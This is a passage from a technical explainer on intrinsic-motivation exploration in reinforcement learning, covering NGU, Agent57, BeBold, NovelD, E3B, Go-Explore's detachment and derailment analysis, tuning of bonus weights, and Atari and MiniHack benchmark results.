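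A lifelong bonus is even less useful when every episode has a new map. In a *procedurally generated* environment, a program builds each level from a random seed, and the agent must learn a policy that works on maps it has never seen. Researchers often use MiniGrid, a set of small grid worlds with rooms, keys and doors, and MiniHack, a set of tasks based on the dungeon game *NetHack*.

If the agent counts whole states, including the layout of the map, every state on a new map has a count of zero, however many maps the agent has explored. The bonus doesn't fade from one map to the next, and an exact lifelong count becomes the same as an episodic one. If the agent counts only positions, then after 10,000 visits to each position, the bonus is 0.01 everywhere on a new map. The top left corner gets this small bonus even if it contains a room that no earlier map had.

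### Never Give Up

The Never Give Up agent (NGU) combines both kinds of novelty. It stores the features of every state it visits in the current episode, and trains those features to predict its own actions, as ICM does. The episodic bonus depends on how close the current features f(x) are to the stored ones:

$$r^{\mathrm{epi}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\sum_{f_i \in N_k} K(f(x), f_i)} + c}, \qquad K(x,y) = \frac{\epsilon}{d^2(x,y)/d_m^2 + \epsilon}$$

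N_k is the set of the k nearest stored states, d is the distance between two sets of features, and d_m² is a running average of the squared distance to the k-th neighbour. Both ε and c are 0.001. The similarity K is 1 for an exact repeat and about 0.001 at the typical distance d_m, so the sum is roughly the number of earlier visits to this state in the episode. With ten neighbours, the bonus is 9.9 if all are at the typical distance, 0.99 if one is an exact repeat, and 0.50 if four are.

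NGU then multiplies the episodic bonus by a lifelong factor based on the RND error:

$$r^{\mathrm{i}} = r^{\mathrm{epi}} \cdot \min\{\max\{\alpha, 1\}, 5\}, \qquad \alpha = 1 + \frac{\mathrm{err} - \mu}{\sigma}$$

where μ and σ are the running mean and standard deviation of the error. An error two standard deviations above average triples the bonus, while an error at or below average leaves it unchanged. Lifelong novelty can therefore raise the bonus up to five times but never reduce it. Badia and colleagues want the agent to keep revisiting familiar places, since it may not have fully explored them.

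"Never Give Up" (NGU) tested this in a maze of 21 × 21 cells that changed every episode. Walking into a wall ended the episode, and the walls changed colour at random at every step, so the agent almost never saw the same picture twice. NGU learned to follow each branch as far as it could and then backtrack, often for a few dozen steps. An agent with untrained features and an RND agent learned only to stay away from the walls, because moving back and forth between two cells was enough to keep producing new pictures.

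Because the bonus never fades, a single policy would always be optimizing partly for the bonus. NGU therefore trains 32 policies in one network, with bonus weights β from 0 to 0.3, and reports scores from the policy with β = 0. In *Pitfall*, where most algorithms learn to stand still, NGU averaged 8,400 points. No earlier method had scored above zero there without demonstrations or hand-made features.

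Whether the lifelong factor helped depended on the game. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, a version with a single policy scored 8,700 with the factor and 3,000 without it. In *Pitfall*, the same version scored 9,400 with it and 15,200 without it, though the scores without it varied widely between runs. Badia and colleagues suggest that RND gives little reward for new rooms in *Pitfall* because the rooms look alike, and that the on-screen timer is a constant source of irrelevant novelty.

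### Agent57

NGU collected the same amount of experience with each of its 32 policies, even though games differ in how much exploration they need. *Agent57* (Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020) instead uses a bandit algorithm to choose a policy for each episode. Each policy has its own β and discount factor. The algorithm chooses using an upper confidence bound on each policy's game score per episode, calculated from recent episodes only because older scores go out of date as the policies change.

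Agent57 also learns the two kinds of reward in separate networks:

$$Q(s,a) = Q^{\mathrm{e}}(s,a) + \beta\,Q^{\mathrm{i}}(s,a)$$

A small test shows why this helps. The agent and a coin start at random places in an empty 15 × 15 room. Reaching the coin earns a reward of 1 and ends the episode, which otherwise lasts 200 steps. The best policy for the task goes straight to the coin. With β = 0.1 and a bonus of 1 for each new cell, an agent could earn up to 20 before discounting by exploring the room without touching the coin, so a policy trained on the bonus avoids it. The bonus resets every episode, so the policy keeps avoiding the coin however long the agent trains. When one network had to learn both policies, the policy with β = 0 struggled to reach the coin as the largest β increased. Using separate networks made that policy much more robust.

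Agent57 was the first learning agent to beat the standard human benchmark on all 57 Atari games. It passed the benchmark on 51 games within 5 billion frames, but *Skiing* took 78 billion, or about 41 years of play at 60 frames per second. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (Kapturowski, Campos et al., 2022) describes a successor, MEME, that beat the benchmark on every game within 390 million frames, or about 75 days of play. The improvement came from faster and more stable learning, with no new measure of novelty.

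### A bonus at the boundary

NGU rewards the agent for being in a new state. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *BeBold*, reward it for moving from a familiar state s to a less familiar one s′:

$$r^{\mathrm{i}} = \max\!\Big(\frac{1}{N(s')} - \frac{1}{N(s)},\,0\Big)\cdot \mathbf{1}\{N_e(s')=1\}$$

N is the lifelong count and N_e is the count within the episode. The last factor is 1 on the first visit to a state in an episode and 0 afterwards. Without it, the agent could step back and forth across the boundary and collect the same increase each time, because the maximum prevents any loss on the way back.

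If the states along a corridor have lifelong counts of 100, 50, 10, 2 and 1, the four steps earn 0.01, 0.08, 0.40 and 0.50. The total is 1/1 − 1/100 = 0.99, because the terms in between cancel. A long corridor thus earns no more than a short one, whereas an ordinary count bonus makes the long one more attractive.

In practice, the RND error replaces 1/N. The later version of the method, by Zhang, Xu and colleagues in *NovelD*, uses

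$$r^{\mathrm{i}} = \max\big(b(s') - c\,b(s),\,0\big)\cdot \mathbf{1}\{N_e(s')=1\}$$

where b is the RND error and c is a constant. With c = 1, a step between two equally new states earns nothing. With c = 0.1, it earns 90% of the full error, so a longer stretch of new states is again worth more.

BeBold solved the 12 hardest MiniGrid tasks within 120 million steps. In the largest of them, the agent has to find keys hidden in boxes and move balls that block the doors, and it gets no reward until the end. Every other method in the test, including RND and ICM, scored zero on half of the tasks.

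### From counts to an ellipse

The first-visit rule works only if the agent can recognize a repeat. MiniHack observations include a step counter, so no two observations in an episode are identical, and the rule never takes effect. Henaff, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Exploration via Elliptical Episodic Bonuses*, found that NovelD performed poorly there. When it counted only the agent's position, it did very well on navigation tasks but failed every task that required using objects. When it counted only the game's text messages, it did well on the object tasks but poorly on navigation.

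Their method, E3B, replaces the count with a bonus that works on any list of features φ(s):

$$b(s) = \phi(s)^{\top} C^{-1}\,\phi(s), \qquad C = \lambda I + \sum_{j} \phi_j\,\phi_j^{\top}$$

Here φⱼ is the feature vector of the j-th state of the episode, and the sum covers every state before the current one. C therefore records which directions in feature space the agent has already covered in the episode. I is the identity matrix, and the small constant λ ensures that C has an inverse.

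To see the connection with counts, suppose each state has its own feature, which is 1 in that state and 0 everywhere else (a *one-hot* encoding). The product φ(s)φ(s)ᵀ is then a matrix with a single 1, on the diagonal in the place for s. Adding these matrices up puts the number of earlier visits to each state, N_e(s), on the diagonal, and λI adds λ to each entry. The inverse of a diagonal matrix has the inverse of each entry, and multiplying by φ(s) on both sides picks out the entry for s:

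$$b(s) = \frac{1}{N_e(s) + \lambda}$$

With λ = 0.1, the bonus is 10 on the first visit, 0.91 on the second and 0.48 on the third.

This is the 1/N form of the bonus, and taking the square root of b would give the 1/√N form. Kolter and Ng's theorem against 1/N bonuses concerns an agent that permanently abandons an option after too few tries. An episodic count resets each episode, which gives the agent another chance to try the option, so the theorem does not apply directly. However, MBIE-EB's guarantee does not cover E3B either.

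With general features, the bonus also rewards states that are only partly new. Suppose the agent has been in a state with features (1, 0) a hundred times. C then has 100.1 and 0.1 on its diagonal. Another visit to that state earns a bonus of 0.01, a state with features (0, 1) earns 10, and one with features (0.6, 0.8) earns 0.36/100.1 + 0.64/0.1 = 6.4. States with the same bonus lie on an ellipse, which is long in the directions the agent has covered and short in the others.

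E3B learns its features by predicting the agent's actions. On 16 MiniHack tasks, it did better overall than every other method in the comparison, including the versions of NovelD that counted positions or messages. It did significantly worse with random features or with C computed over the agent's whole lifetime. In Habitat, a simulator of real indoor spaces, an agent trained only on E3B's bonus saw much more of unfamiliar buildings than agents trained with RND, ICM or NovelD.

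### When each kind of novelty wins

Henaff, Jiang and Raileanu (2023), in *A Study of Global and Episodic Bonuses for Exploration in Contextual MDPs*, compared the two kinds of novelty directly. Their lifelong bonus was 1/√N, and their episodic bonus was 1 on the first visit in an episode and 0 afterwards. In the main task, MultiRoom, the agent had to cross six rooms to an exit, and touching the walls, which were made of lava, ended the episode. These are average rewards over five runs. The last column multiplies the two bonuses together:

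| Task | What the agent counts | Number of maps | Lifelong | Episodic | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiRoom | Positions | 1 | 0.99 | 0.83 | – |
| MultiRoom | Positions | 3 | 0.59 | 0.92 | – |
| MultiRoom | Positions | 5 | 0.23 | 0.98 | – |
| MultiRoom | Positions | 10 | 0.02 | 0.78 | – |
| MultiRoom | Positions | Unlimited | 0.00 | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| MultiRoom | Messages | Unlimited | 0.99 | 0.59 | 0.97 |
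| KeyRoom | Messages | Unlimited | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| Corridors | Positions | 1 | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.91 |

When the agent counted positions, ten maps were enough to make the lifelong bonus useless. When it counted the game's messages instead, the agent almost solved the same task with the same bonus, even with unlimited maps. A lifelong bonus leads the agent through positions or messages one after another as each becomes familiar. The message that a door has opened indicates progress on every map, so an agent that learns to seek it does well on all of them. A given position is close to the exit on only some maps, and its bonus may be gone before the agent reaches a map where that position matters.

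Henaff and colleagues computed how valuable each position or message was on different maps and measured how similar those values were between maps, with 1 meaning identical. With unlimited MultiRoom maps, the average similarity was 0.20 for positions and 0.95 for messages. With three maps, it was 0.47 for positions, and the lifelong bonus still worked part of the time.

### Paid again for the same tour

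In the Corridors task, where the map never changed, the episodic bonus did badly and its results varied widely between runs. Henaff and colleagues explain the failure with a simpler example. Several corridors lead away from the start, each takes a whole episode to cross, and only one has a reward at the end. Every corridor offers the same number of first visits, so an agent that learns to walk down one earns the maximum bonus and has no reason to try another. With ten corridors, it has a one in ten chance of picking the right one. A lifelong bonus would shrink with repeated visits to the first corridor until the agent tried another.

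This failure is peculiar to episodic novelty. The agent is paid again in every episode for touring what it already knows. Suppose a tour of 100 cells, each with 10,000 lifelong visits, takes the whole episode. Another route passes through 50 of these cells and then 50 that the agent has never entered. An episodic bonus of 1 per first visit makes both routes worth 100. The product of the two bonuses,

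$$b(s) = \frac{\mathbf{1}\{N_e(s)=1\}}{\sqrt{N(s)}}$$

makes the tour worth 1 and the new route 50.5. NGU's lifelong factor also favours the new route while the new cells have a high RND error. But because the factor never falls below 1, the tour keeps its full episodic value, and the advantage disappears once the error in the new cells is down to average.

The product did well on all four tasks where Henaff and colleagues tried it. On MultiRoom maps with random starting points, the lifelong count grows at about the same rate everywhere, so the episodic part still guides the agent. For images, they multiplied E3B's bonus by RND's. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, where RND did well and E3B poorly, the product nearly matched RND. In Habitat, it did better than RND but worse than E3B alone.

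On the 16 MiniHack tasks, multiplying the lifelong and episodic bonuses greatly improved median performance over E3B, while adding them gave no meaningful improvement. The lifelong bonus shrinks throughout training, but the episodic bonus doesn't. If the episodic bonus is 1 in two states and the lifelong bonuses are 0.02 and 0.01, the sums differ by about 1%, but one product is twice the other.

### Rewards and memory

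An agent that sees only part of its environment also has to remember what it finds. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen, 2026) combined E3B and NovelD with five kinds of network memory and with a network without memory.

In the MysteryPath task, the agent must cross a grid along an invisible path. Stepping off the path sends it back to the start, but the path stays the same for the whole episode, so an agent that remembers its mistakes can avoid repeating them. With a reward only at the goal, all five memory networks succeeded in 14–20% of episodes. Adding E3B raised the success rates of two newer designs, RetNet and GatedDeltaNet, to 56% and 63%, but those of the widely used GRU and LSTM only to 18% and 17%. The network without memory fell from 6% to zero, so visiting more of the grid helped only networks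 that could retain what they found there.

A second task required the agent to find one object and remember it until it reached a junction. Without a bonus, GRU, LSTM and RetNet succeeded about 50% of the time, no better than guessing. With E3B, they reached 91–98%. Remembering one object is easy for any of these memories, so the bonus removed most of the difference between them. In a third task, which required no exploration, the agent saw ten symbols on a fixed schedule and had to repeat them in reverse. Neither bonus changed the results by more than eight percentage points.

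Malegaonkar and colleagues then changed the rewards in MysteryPath. These are the success rates of GRU, one of the two weakest memory designs in this task, and RetNet, one of the two strongest:

| Reward | GRU | GRU with E3B | RetNet | RetNet with E3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only at the goal | 14% | 18% | 16% | 56% |
| Goal, minus a small penalty for each step off the path | 0% | 17% | 0% | 55% |
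| Goal, plus a reward for each step forward on the path | 31% | 18% | 75% | 61% |
| Goal, plus a tiny reward for re-entering known cells | 3% | 18% | 7% | 55% |

The penalty was only 1/128 per step and did not change which policy was best, but without a bonus every network learned to stay on cells already known to be safe. Both bonuses made the memory networks explore again, although NovelD's bonus was only about 0.3 times the penalty.

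The last two rows show that the frequency of reward does not determine whether a bonus helps. Both rewards come often, but only the reward for moving forward trains the agent to remember the path, and E3B did harm only with that reward. NovelD did less harm with it, probably because it gives a bonus on fewer steps, and it raised GatedDeltaNet's success rate from 67% to 82%.

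## Losing track of the frontier: detachment and derailment

A novelty bonus is highest at the *frontier*, the edge of what the agent has reached. To keep exploring there, the agent has to return to it in later episodes. *Go-Explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga et al., 2019) suggests that agents with intrinsic rewards fail at this in two ways, which it calls detachment and derailment.

*First return, then explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2021) defines *detachment* as losing track of interesting areas to explore from. An area is interesting if evidence, such as a low visit count, suggests that it could lead somewhere new. The agent loses track of the area when it stops visiting before exploring it thoroughly. *Derailment* happens when the agent's exploratory actions prevent it from returning to a state it has already reached.

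### Two mazes

The standard illustration of detachment is a hypothetical agent that starts every episode between a west maze and an east maze. By chance it enters the west maze first, and the bonus leads it through about half the maze. Random variation in its behaviour then takes it into the east maze, where everything is new, and it explores the whole maze. Meanwhile, training on the east maze overwrites what its network had learned about the west. The agent has also used up the bonus on the path to the western frontier, so no reward leads it back to the unexplored half.

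Suppose each maze is a corridor of 100 cells and the bonus is 1/√N. The agent has visited the first 50 western cells and all 100 eastern cells 10,000 times each, and the 51st western cell once. If it walks the full eastern corridor now, it earns a total bonus of 100 × 0.01 = 1. If it walked the full western corridor, it would earn about 50, nearly all of it beyond the 50th cell. But if the agent has forgotten the western route and goes wrong after ten cells, it earns only 0.1, so it learns to prefer the east. It earned 10 from those same ten cells on its first visit. The eastern bonus keeps shrinking, but the agent would have to visit every eastern cell a million times before it also earned only 0.1 for walking the full eastern corridor.

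### What the argument assumes

The largest bonus is still in the west, but the agent has no record of it. MBIE-EB plans ahead for its bonuses, so it would eventually calculate that the west is worth more. Detachment requires an agent that discovers a bonus only by reaching it, forgets how it got there and keeps no separate record of places. The bonus along the route must also be used up, or the agent could relearn the route the way it first did.

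A replay buffer could in theory prevent this forgetting. However, a buffer of a million transitions holds only 10,000 walks of 100 steps, so the eastern walks in this example would replace all the data from the west. Ecoffet and colleagues add that very large buffers make training less stable. They also considered letting the bonus grow back over time, but the agent could then keep repeating the same cycle. An episodic bonus keeps the western route attractive, but it also rewards the agent for revisiting the east.

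The example also makes the western route look worse than it usually would be. An agent normally visits the first cell of a route more often than the fiftieth, so the remaining bonus rises towards the frontier and gives some guidance to an agent that gets partway in. The mazes show how detachment could happen, but they are not evidence of how often it happens.

### Derailment

An agent with a count-based bonus still relies on random actions to find new states, and it usually keeps taking random actions while returning to states it has already found.

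In a corridor of 100 cells where any wrong action ends the episode, an epsilon-greedy agent with two actions and ε = 0.1 reaches the end in only 0.6% of attempts (0.95¹⁰⁰), even if it knows the route perfectly. Lowering ε to 0.02 raises this to 37%, but the agent then takes a random action only about once every 50 steps, even after it reaches the end, where it should be exploring. Reducing ε during training has a similar problem, because the agent can't reach distant states until ε is too low for it to explore much there.

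A policy that assigns probabilities to actions could, in principle, learn to act predictably in familiar places and randomly in new ones. Ecoffet and colleagues doubt that this happens reliably, since neural networks are often overconfident about inputs unlike their training data. Designers usually counter this overconfidence by adding a reward for randomness, but that reward applies equally along the whole route, including the familiar parts.

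### How Go-Explore works

Go-Explore remembers places explicitly and separates returning from exploring. It groups similar states into *cells* and keeps an *archive* of every cell it has reached, which at first contains only the starting state. For each cell, the archive stores the best sequence of actions found so far for getting there, along with its score and length. The algorithm then repeats four steps:

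1. Select a cell from the archive, with a preference for rarely visited ones.
2. Return to that cell without taking exploratory actions.
3. Explore from there.
4. Add any new cells to the archive. If the agent reached a known cell with a higher score, or with the same score in fewer steps, replace the stored sequence.

In the version for Atari games, a cell is a shrunken grey picture of the screen. The 2019 version used a fixed size of 11 × 8 pixels. The 2021 version adjusts the size and the number of grey levels during the run, by maximizing

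$$O = \frac{H}{\sqrt{\,|n/T-1|+1\,}}$$

Here n is the number of cells that a sample of recent screens falls into, T is the target for n, and H measures, from 0 to 1, how evenly the screens are spread over those cells. A perfectly even spread over T cells scores 1, and any spread over 4T cells scores at most 0.5. This automates the choice that Tang and colleagues made by trying different code lengths, although someone still has to set T.

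The probability of selecting a cell is proportional to its weight,

$$W = \frac{1}{\sqrt{C_{\text{seen}}+1}}$$

where C_seen is the number of exploration rounds in which the agent has visited the cell. If three cells have counts of 0, 3 and 99, their weights are 1, 0.5 and 0.1, so the algorithm selects them with probabilities of 62.5%, 31.25% and 6.25%.

This weight is nearly the same expression as the square-root bonus, but the agent doesn't have to learn from it, so a change in a count affects the next selection. If an archive held the counts from the two-maze example, the 150 familiar cells would have a total weight of 1.5 and the 51st western cell a weight of 0.71, so Go-Explore would return to the abandoned frontier in about a third of its rounds.

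That share falls as the archive grows. With 10,000 familiar cells instead of 150, it would be 0.7%. *TopoExplore* proves that this dilution affects any selection rule in which the highest and lowest scores stay within a fixed ratio. Its method searches for unvisited regions surrounded by archived cells and gives those cells extra weight. With this weighting, the agent found the goal in 167 of 189 small test worlds, up from 152. The weighting did not change the score in *Montezuma's Revenge*, where such enclosed regions are rare.

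In the third step, the Atari version takes 100 random actions, each with a 95% chance of repeating the previous one so that the agent keeps moving in one direction. This phase needs no neural network.

### Restoring a state or learning the way back

The fastest way to return to a cell is to save the simulator's state when the agent first reaches it and reload that state later. Go-Explore could also replay the stored actions if the game is deterministic, but Ecoffet and colleagues found that loading saved states cut the number of simulated steps by at least a factor of ten.

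This method produces sequences of actions, not a policy, and a fixed sequence can fail as soon as anything in the game changes. Standard Atari tests use *sticky actions*, where each step has a 25% chance of repeating the previous action instead of using the agent's new one. Go-Explore therefore needs a second phase, *robustification*, in which a network learns to achieve the same score with sticky actions. This phase uses Salimans and Chen's backward curriculum, with recordings from the search instead of from a human player. Only 40% of the attempts in 2019 succeeded with a single recording, but all five attempts with ten recordings from separate searches did.

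The agent can instead return with a goal-conditioned policy. In the 2021 version of this method, the policy follows the stored route cell by cell, with a reward of 1 for each intermediate goal and 3 for the last one. Reaching any of the next ten cells on the route counts, so small deviations don't matter. The agent's actions become more random only when it takes too long to reach the next cell, and only until it gets there, which limits derailment.

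Learning the way back takes more steps but has two advantages. The policy can also choose actions during exploration, which led to about four times as many new cells as random actions did. Learning to return also avoids routes that depend on luck. Ecoffet and colleagues give the example of a robot crossing a busy highway. A search that saves its progress after each lucky step can find a path straight through the traffic that no policy could follow reliably. A robot that has to make its own way back each time is much more likely to learn to use the overpass.

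### The Atari results and what followed

The 2021 experiments concentrated on eleven games that were hard to explore or in which no algorithm had yet beaten the average human under sticky actions. The table compares the robustified policies, which used no game-specific knowledge, with the best earlier results and with Agent57, the bonus-driven agent from the last section:

| Game | Earlier best | Average human | Agent57 | Go-Explore |
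|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Berzerk* | 1,383 | 2,630 | 61,508 | 197,376 |
| *Bowling* | 69 | 160 | 251 | 260 |
| *Centipede* | 10,166 | 12,017 | 412,848 | 1,422,628 |
| *Freeway* | 34 | 30 | 33 | 34 |
| *Gravitar* | 3,906 | 3,351 | 19,214 | 7,588 |
| *Montezuma's Revenge* | 11,618 | 4,753 | 9,352 | 43,791 |
| *Pitfall* | 0 | 6,463 | 18,756 | 6,954 |
| *Private Eye* | 26,364 | 69,571 | 79,717 | 95,756 |
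| *Skiing* | −10,386 | −4,336 | −4,203 | −3,660 |
| *Solaris* | 3,282 | 12,326 | 44,200 | 19,671 |
| *Venture* | 1,916 | 1,187 | 2,628 | 2,281 |

Go-Explore beat the average human in all eleven games, though only narrowly in *Pitfall*. It beat Agent57 in seven of them, using 30 to 40 billion frames per game while Agent57 used 100 billion. Agent57 also played without sticky actions, which made its task easier.

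Average scores rose sharply, to 1,731,645 in *Montezuma's Revenge* and 102,571 in *Pitfall*, when each cell recorded the character's room and position. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, cells also recorded the level and the keys held. The human record for that game was 1.2 million.

By 2026, a search could do nearly as well in *Pitfall* without such knowledge. The algorithm in *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* also restores saved states, but has no cells or archive. It runs four groups of 32 copies of the game in parallel. When a copy loses a life, the algorithm replaces it with a duplicate of the group's best surviving copy, the one with the highest score or, if scores are tied, the highest RND error. After robustification, the policies averaged 196,312 in *Montezuma's Revenge*, 101,972 in *Pitfall* and 6,436 in *Venture*. In the same comparison, the best scores among agents trained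 on intrinsic rewards were about 14,500, 16,200 and 2,600. The search still depends on novelty, since it failed when it chose which copies to duplicate without using the RND error.

The games remain hard for an agent that can't restore states and learns from a single copy of the game. *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* introduced Wayfarer in October 2026. This agent learns *options*, skills it can run for many steps as a single decision. It adds no random actions of its own while an option is running, which should reduce derailment. In *Private Eye*, one option learned to reach an important object, which takes about 600 correct decisions with single actions. After 200 million frames with sticky actions, Wayfarer did better than the three other agents compared in *Montezuma's Revenge* and *Private Eye*, but did not beat the human score in either game. None of the four agents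 scored above zero in *Pitfall*.

### The shelf task

Atari scores from different papers reflect many differences between algorithms. Ecoffet and colleagues ran a more controlled comparison with a simulated robot arm, which had to pick up an object and put it on a particular one of four shelves. Two of the shelves were behind latched doors. The arm received a reward only when it put the object on the correct shelf.

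Each cell recorded the position of the gripper, whether the robot was touching or grasping the object, and whether the object was on the target shelf. For the shelves with doors, it also recorded the positions of the door and latch. Go-Explore restored saved states and took 30 random actions from each. It found a way to complete the task for every shelf within 20 million frames, and 99% of the robustification runs then produced a reliable policy.

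The control was a PPO agent with a bonus of 1/√n, where n was the visit count for the same cells. It found no reward in a billion frames, 50 times as many as Go-Explore's search used, and reached only a fraction of the cells. (The paper's methods section gives 2 billion frames for these runs.) PPO without a bonus found no reward either.

The counts suggest that the control usually failed at grasping. In all 20 runs that Ecoffet and colleagues analysed, the robot touched the object and grasped it at least once. In 18 of them, the count for grasping was less than a tenth of the count for touching. In one of the other two, the robot never lifted the object, and in the other, it lifted the object less than a tenth as often as it grasped it. Grasping often had one of the lowest counts of anything the robot had done, and therefore one of the highest bonuses, but the robot still could not grasp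 reliably.

Ecoffet and colleagues interpret this as derailment. It does not look like detachment, because the bonus for grasping was still high. But we can't tell from the counts whether random actions spoiled a grasp the policy had learned or whether PPO never learned the grasp from so few examples. Repeating the runs with less randomness in the actions would help separate the two explanations.

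It is also unclear how much of Go-Explore's advantage came from restoring states. Restoring a state adds no frames to the count, but this can't explain the whole gap. If Go-Explore had replayed 300 steps, the full length of the control's episodes, before every 30 steps of exploration, its search would have taken 220 million frames instead of 20 million. That is still less than a quarter of the control's one billion frames.

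The larger advantage is that Go-Explore needs to grasp the object only once. It can then load the state with the object already in the gripper any number of times, while the control has to learn to grasp reliably before it can explore later steps. *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* cites theoretical work showing that access to saved states makes learning efficient in some settings where ordinary reinforcement learning is provably inefficient.

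The factor of 50 also applies only to the search for a first success. Successful robustification runs took up to 2 billion more frames, so the total needed to produce a working policy was much closer to the number of frames the control used. The control still had no success after a similar amount of experience.

Whether restoring states is legitimate depends on the application. Ecoffet and colleagues distinguish tasks where only the final policy must handle randomness from tasks where the agent also faces it during training. Much of robotics belongs to the first group, because robots often train in simulators before they operate in the real world. The shelf result is weak evidence for robots that must learn on physical hardware, because Ecoffet and colleagues did not test the version with a learned return policy on that task.

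"First return, then explore" tested a version of Go-Explore that returns to cells with a trained policy instead of restoring saved states. Using cells based on room and position, this version averaged 97,728 points in *Montezuma's Revenge* and 20,093 in *Pitfall*, well above the human averages. With similar cells, the version that restored states scored about 18 times as much in *Montezuma's Revenge* and five times as much in *Pitfall*.

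## When the bonus competes with the task

Go-Explore's search uses visit counts only to choose where to explore next. Most other agents add a bonus rⁱ to the task's reward rᵉ and learn from the sum, rᵉ + βrⁱ. This causes three problems: someone has to choose β for each task, the bonus keeps changing while the agent learns from it, and a large bonus can make a policy that never finishes the task score higher than one that does.

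### Choosing the weight

The best β depends on the bonus as well as the task. In *On Bonus-Based Exploration Methods in the Arcade Learning Environment*, Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2021) tuned four bonuses on *Montezuma's Revenge* with the same learning algorithm. The best β was 0.1 for PixelCNN pseudo-counts, 0.005 for ICM, 0.0005 for CTS pseudo-counts and 0.00005 for RND. The two pseudo-count bonuses have the same form, 1/√N̂, but their best β values differ by a factor of 200. When the team tuned CTS on five other games instead, its best β fell to 0.0001.

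Prediction errors also vary greatly in size between environments and during training. Burda and colleagues therefore divide RND's bonus by a running estimate of the standard deviation of the intrinsic returns. This keeps the bonus on a consistent scale, but someone still has to decide how much exploration the task needs.

A bonus can also be too small. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, using a key early earns points immediately. Burda and colleagues found that their agent got too little intrinsic reward to make up for those points, so it rarely saved the two keys it needed to finish the first level.

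### A moving target

A count-based bonus depends on the agent's visit counts, which the agent usually can't observe. Entering the same room might earn a bonus of 1 on the first visit and 0.1 on the hundredth, even though the agent sees the same screen both times. In *Improving Intrinsic Exploration by Creating Stationary Objectives*, Creus Castanyer, Romoff and Berseth (2023) point out that standard learning algorithms assume a fixed reward rule, and that without one there may be no best policy that depends only on what the agent currently sees.

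A replay buffer makes this worse if it stores each bonus as the agent earned it. After 100 visits to a room, the current bonus is 0.1, but the 100 stored bonuses average 0.19, so the agent learns from a value almost twice as high. An agent can also fail if it updates its policy only between episodes, because it may go to the most novel state it knows and stay there for the whole episode, even though the bonus falls at every step (Whitney, Bloesch et al., 2021, *Decoupled Exploration and Exploitation Policies for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning*).

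Lowering β doesn't immediately correct the agent's value estimates. *Intrinsic Exploration as Multi-Objective RL* (2020) notes that bonuses already included in Q stay there, and that a new weight affects only future rewards.

### Touring instead of finishing

Suppose the agent is next to an exit that gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. It can also walk around a loop of 50 familiar cells, each of which gives a bonus b. If γ is 0.99 and b stays roughly constant, walking around the loop forever has a value of b/(1 − γ) = 100b, which is higher than the exit's value whenever b is above 0.01. Looping for a while before leaving has a value between these two, so it is never the best choice.

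With a bonus of β/√N and β = 0.1, the loop stays more attractive until the agent has visited each cell 100 times, which takes 5,000 steps. Increasing β tenfold, to 1, makes the distortion last a hundred times as long, which is 10,000 visits per cell, or 500,000 steps. If the bonus resets every episode, or comes from noise the agent can never learn to predict, the distortion can be permanent.

The theoretical guarantees make this problem worse because they require a large bonus that shrinks slowly. For the twenty-cell corridor with γ = 0.9, they required a β of about 27. With those settings, the agent would prefer the loop to the exit until it had visited each cell 72,900 times.

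Whitney and colleagues observed this bias in a 40 × 40 grid with one goal. They gave each agent 20 episodes of data from a skilled policy, so that finding the goal was no longer a problem. An ordinary Q-learning agent quickly learned the best route, but an agent with a count bonus kept exploring.

### Dancing with skulls

RND produced a more dangerous version of this behaviour. Burda and colleagues noticed that once their agent had collected all the game rewards it could get reliably, it often kept interacting with things that could kill it. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, it jumped back and forth over a moving skull, moved in between laser gates, and stepped on and off disappearing bridges. They called this "dancing with skulls" and saw similar behaviour in *Pitfall*.

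"Exploration by Random Network Distillation" (RND) suggests that dangerous states in Montezuma's Revenge stay novel because they are hard to reach. An agent that stands on a safe platform collects thousands of similar screens, while one that jumps over a skull gets only a few before it lands or dies. RND's bonus shrinks as its predictor trains on similar screens, so surviving near a skull can keep earning a high bonus.

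The way the agent calculates its return may also contribute. Burda and colleagues let the intrinsic return continue past "game over", because an agent that lost all its future bonuses when it died might become too cautious. This helped the agent find more rooms, but it also removed one reason to avoid risks. The task reward still stops at "game over", but an agent that has already collected every reward it can reliably get gives up little task reward by dying.

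### Sixty Atari games

These problems would matter less if bonuses usually raised scores overall. This was hard to judge from published results because each new bonus came with its own learning algorithm and amount of training. Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2019) therefore tested several bonuses with the same agent in *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment*. The 2021 paper is the full version of this study, which first appeared at a conference in 2020.

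The agent was Rainbow, an improved form of deep Q-learning that replays surprising transitions more often. It trained for 200 million frames per game, with sticky actions. The team compared four bonuses (CTS pseudo-counts, PixelCNN pseudo-counts, ICM and RND) with plain epsilon-greedy exploration and with NoisyNets, which uses no bonus and explores by adding random noise to the network's weights. They tuned the bonuses on *Montezuma's Revenge* and used the same settings on all 60 games.

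The first seven games in the table are the ones usually classed as hard to explore with sparse rewards. The last four are easy to explore.

| Game | Epsilon-greedy | CTS | PixelCNN | ICM | RND | NoisyNets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Montezuma's Revenge* | 780 | 5,028 | 4,652 | 2,796 | 5,199 | 2,435 |
| *Freeway* | 33.6 | 33.6 | 33.6 | 33.6 | 33.7 | 33.9 |
| *Gravitar* | 1,999 | 1,442 | 1,338 | 1,333 | 1,246 | 1,338 |
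| *Pitfall* | −5 | −7 | −11 | −36 | −2 | −16 |
| *Private Eye* | 26,039 | 5,277 | 12,211 | 26,364 | 19,422 | 4,340 |
| *Solaris* | 1,793 | 1,623 | 1,252 | 1,470 | 1,684 | 3,025 |
| *Venture* | 1,592 | 1,356 | 1,537 | 1,556 | 1,555 | 1,646 |
| *Asterix* | 17,337 | 14,856 | 19,092 | 17,287 | 18,773 | 42,993 |
| *Beam Rider* | 5,791 | 5,434 | 4,604 | 6,499 | 6,416 | 6,016 |
| *Seaquest* | 16,045 | 27,028 | 11,186 | 15,470 | 11,821 | 20,898 |
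| *Space Invaders* | 4,172 | 2,229 | 4,218 | 4,936 | 3,232 | 9,719 |

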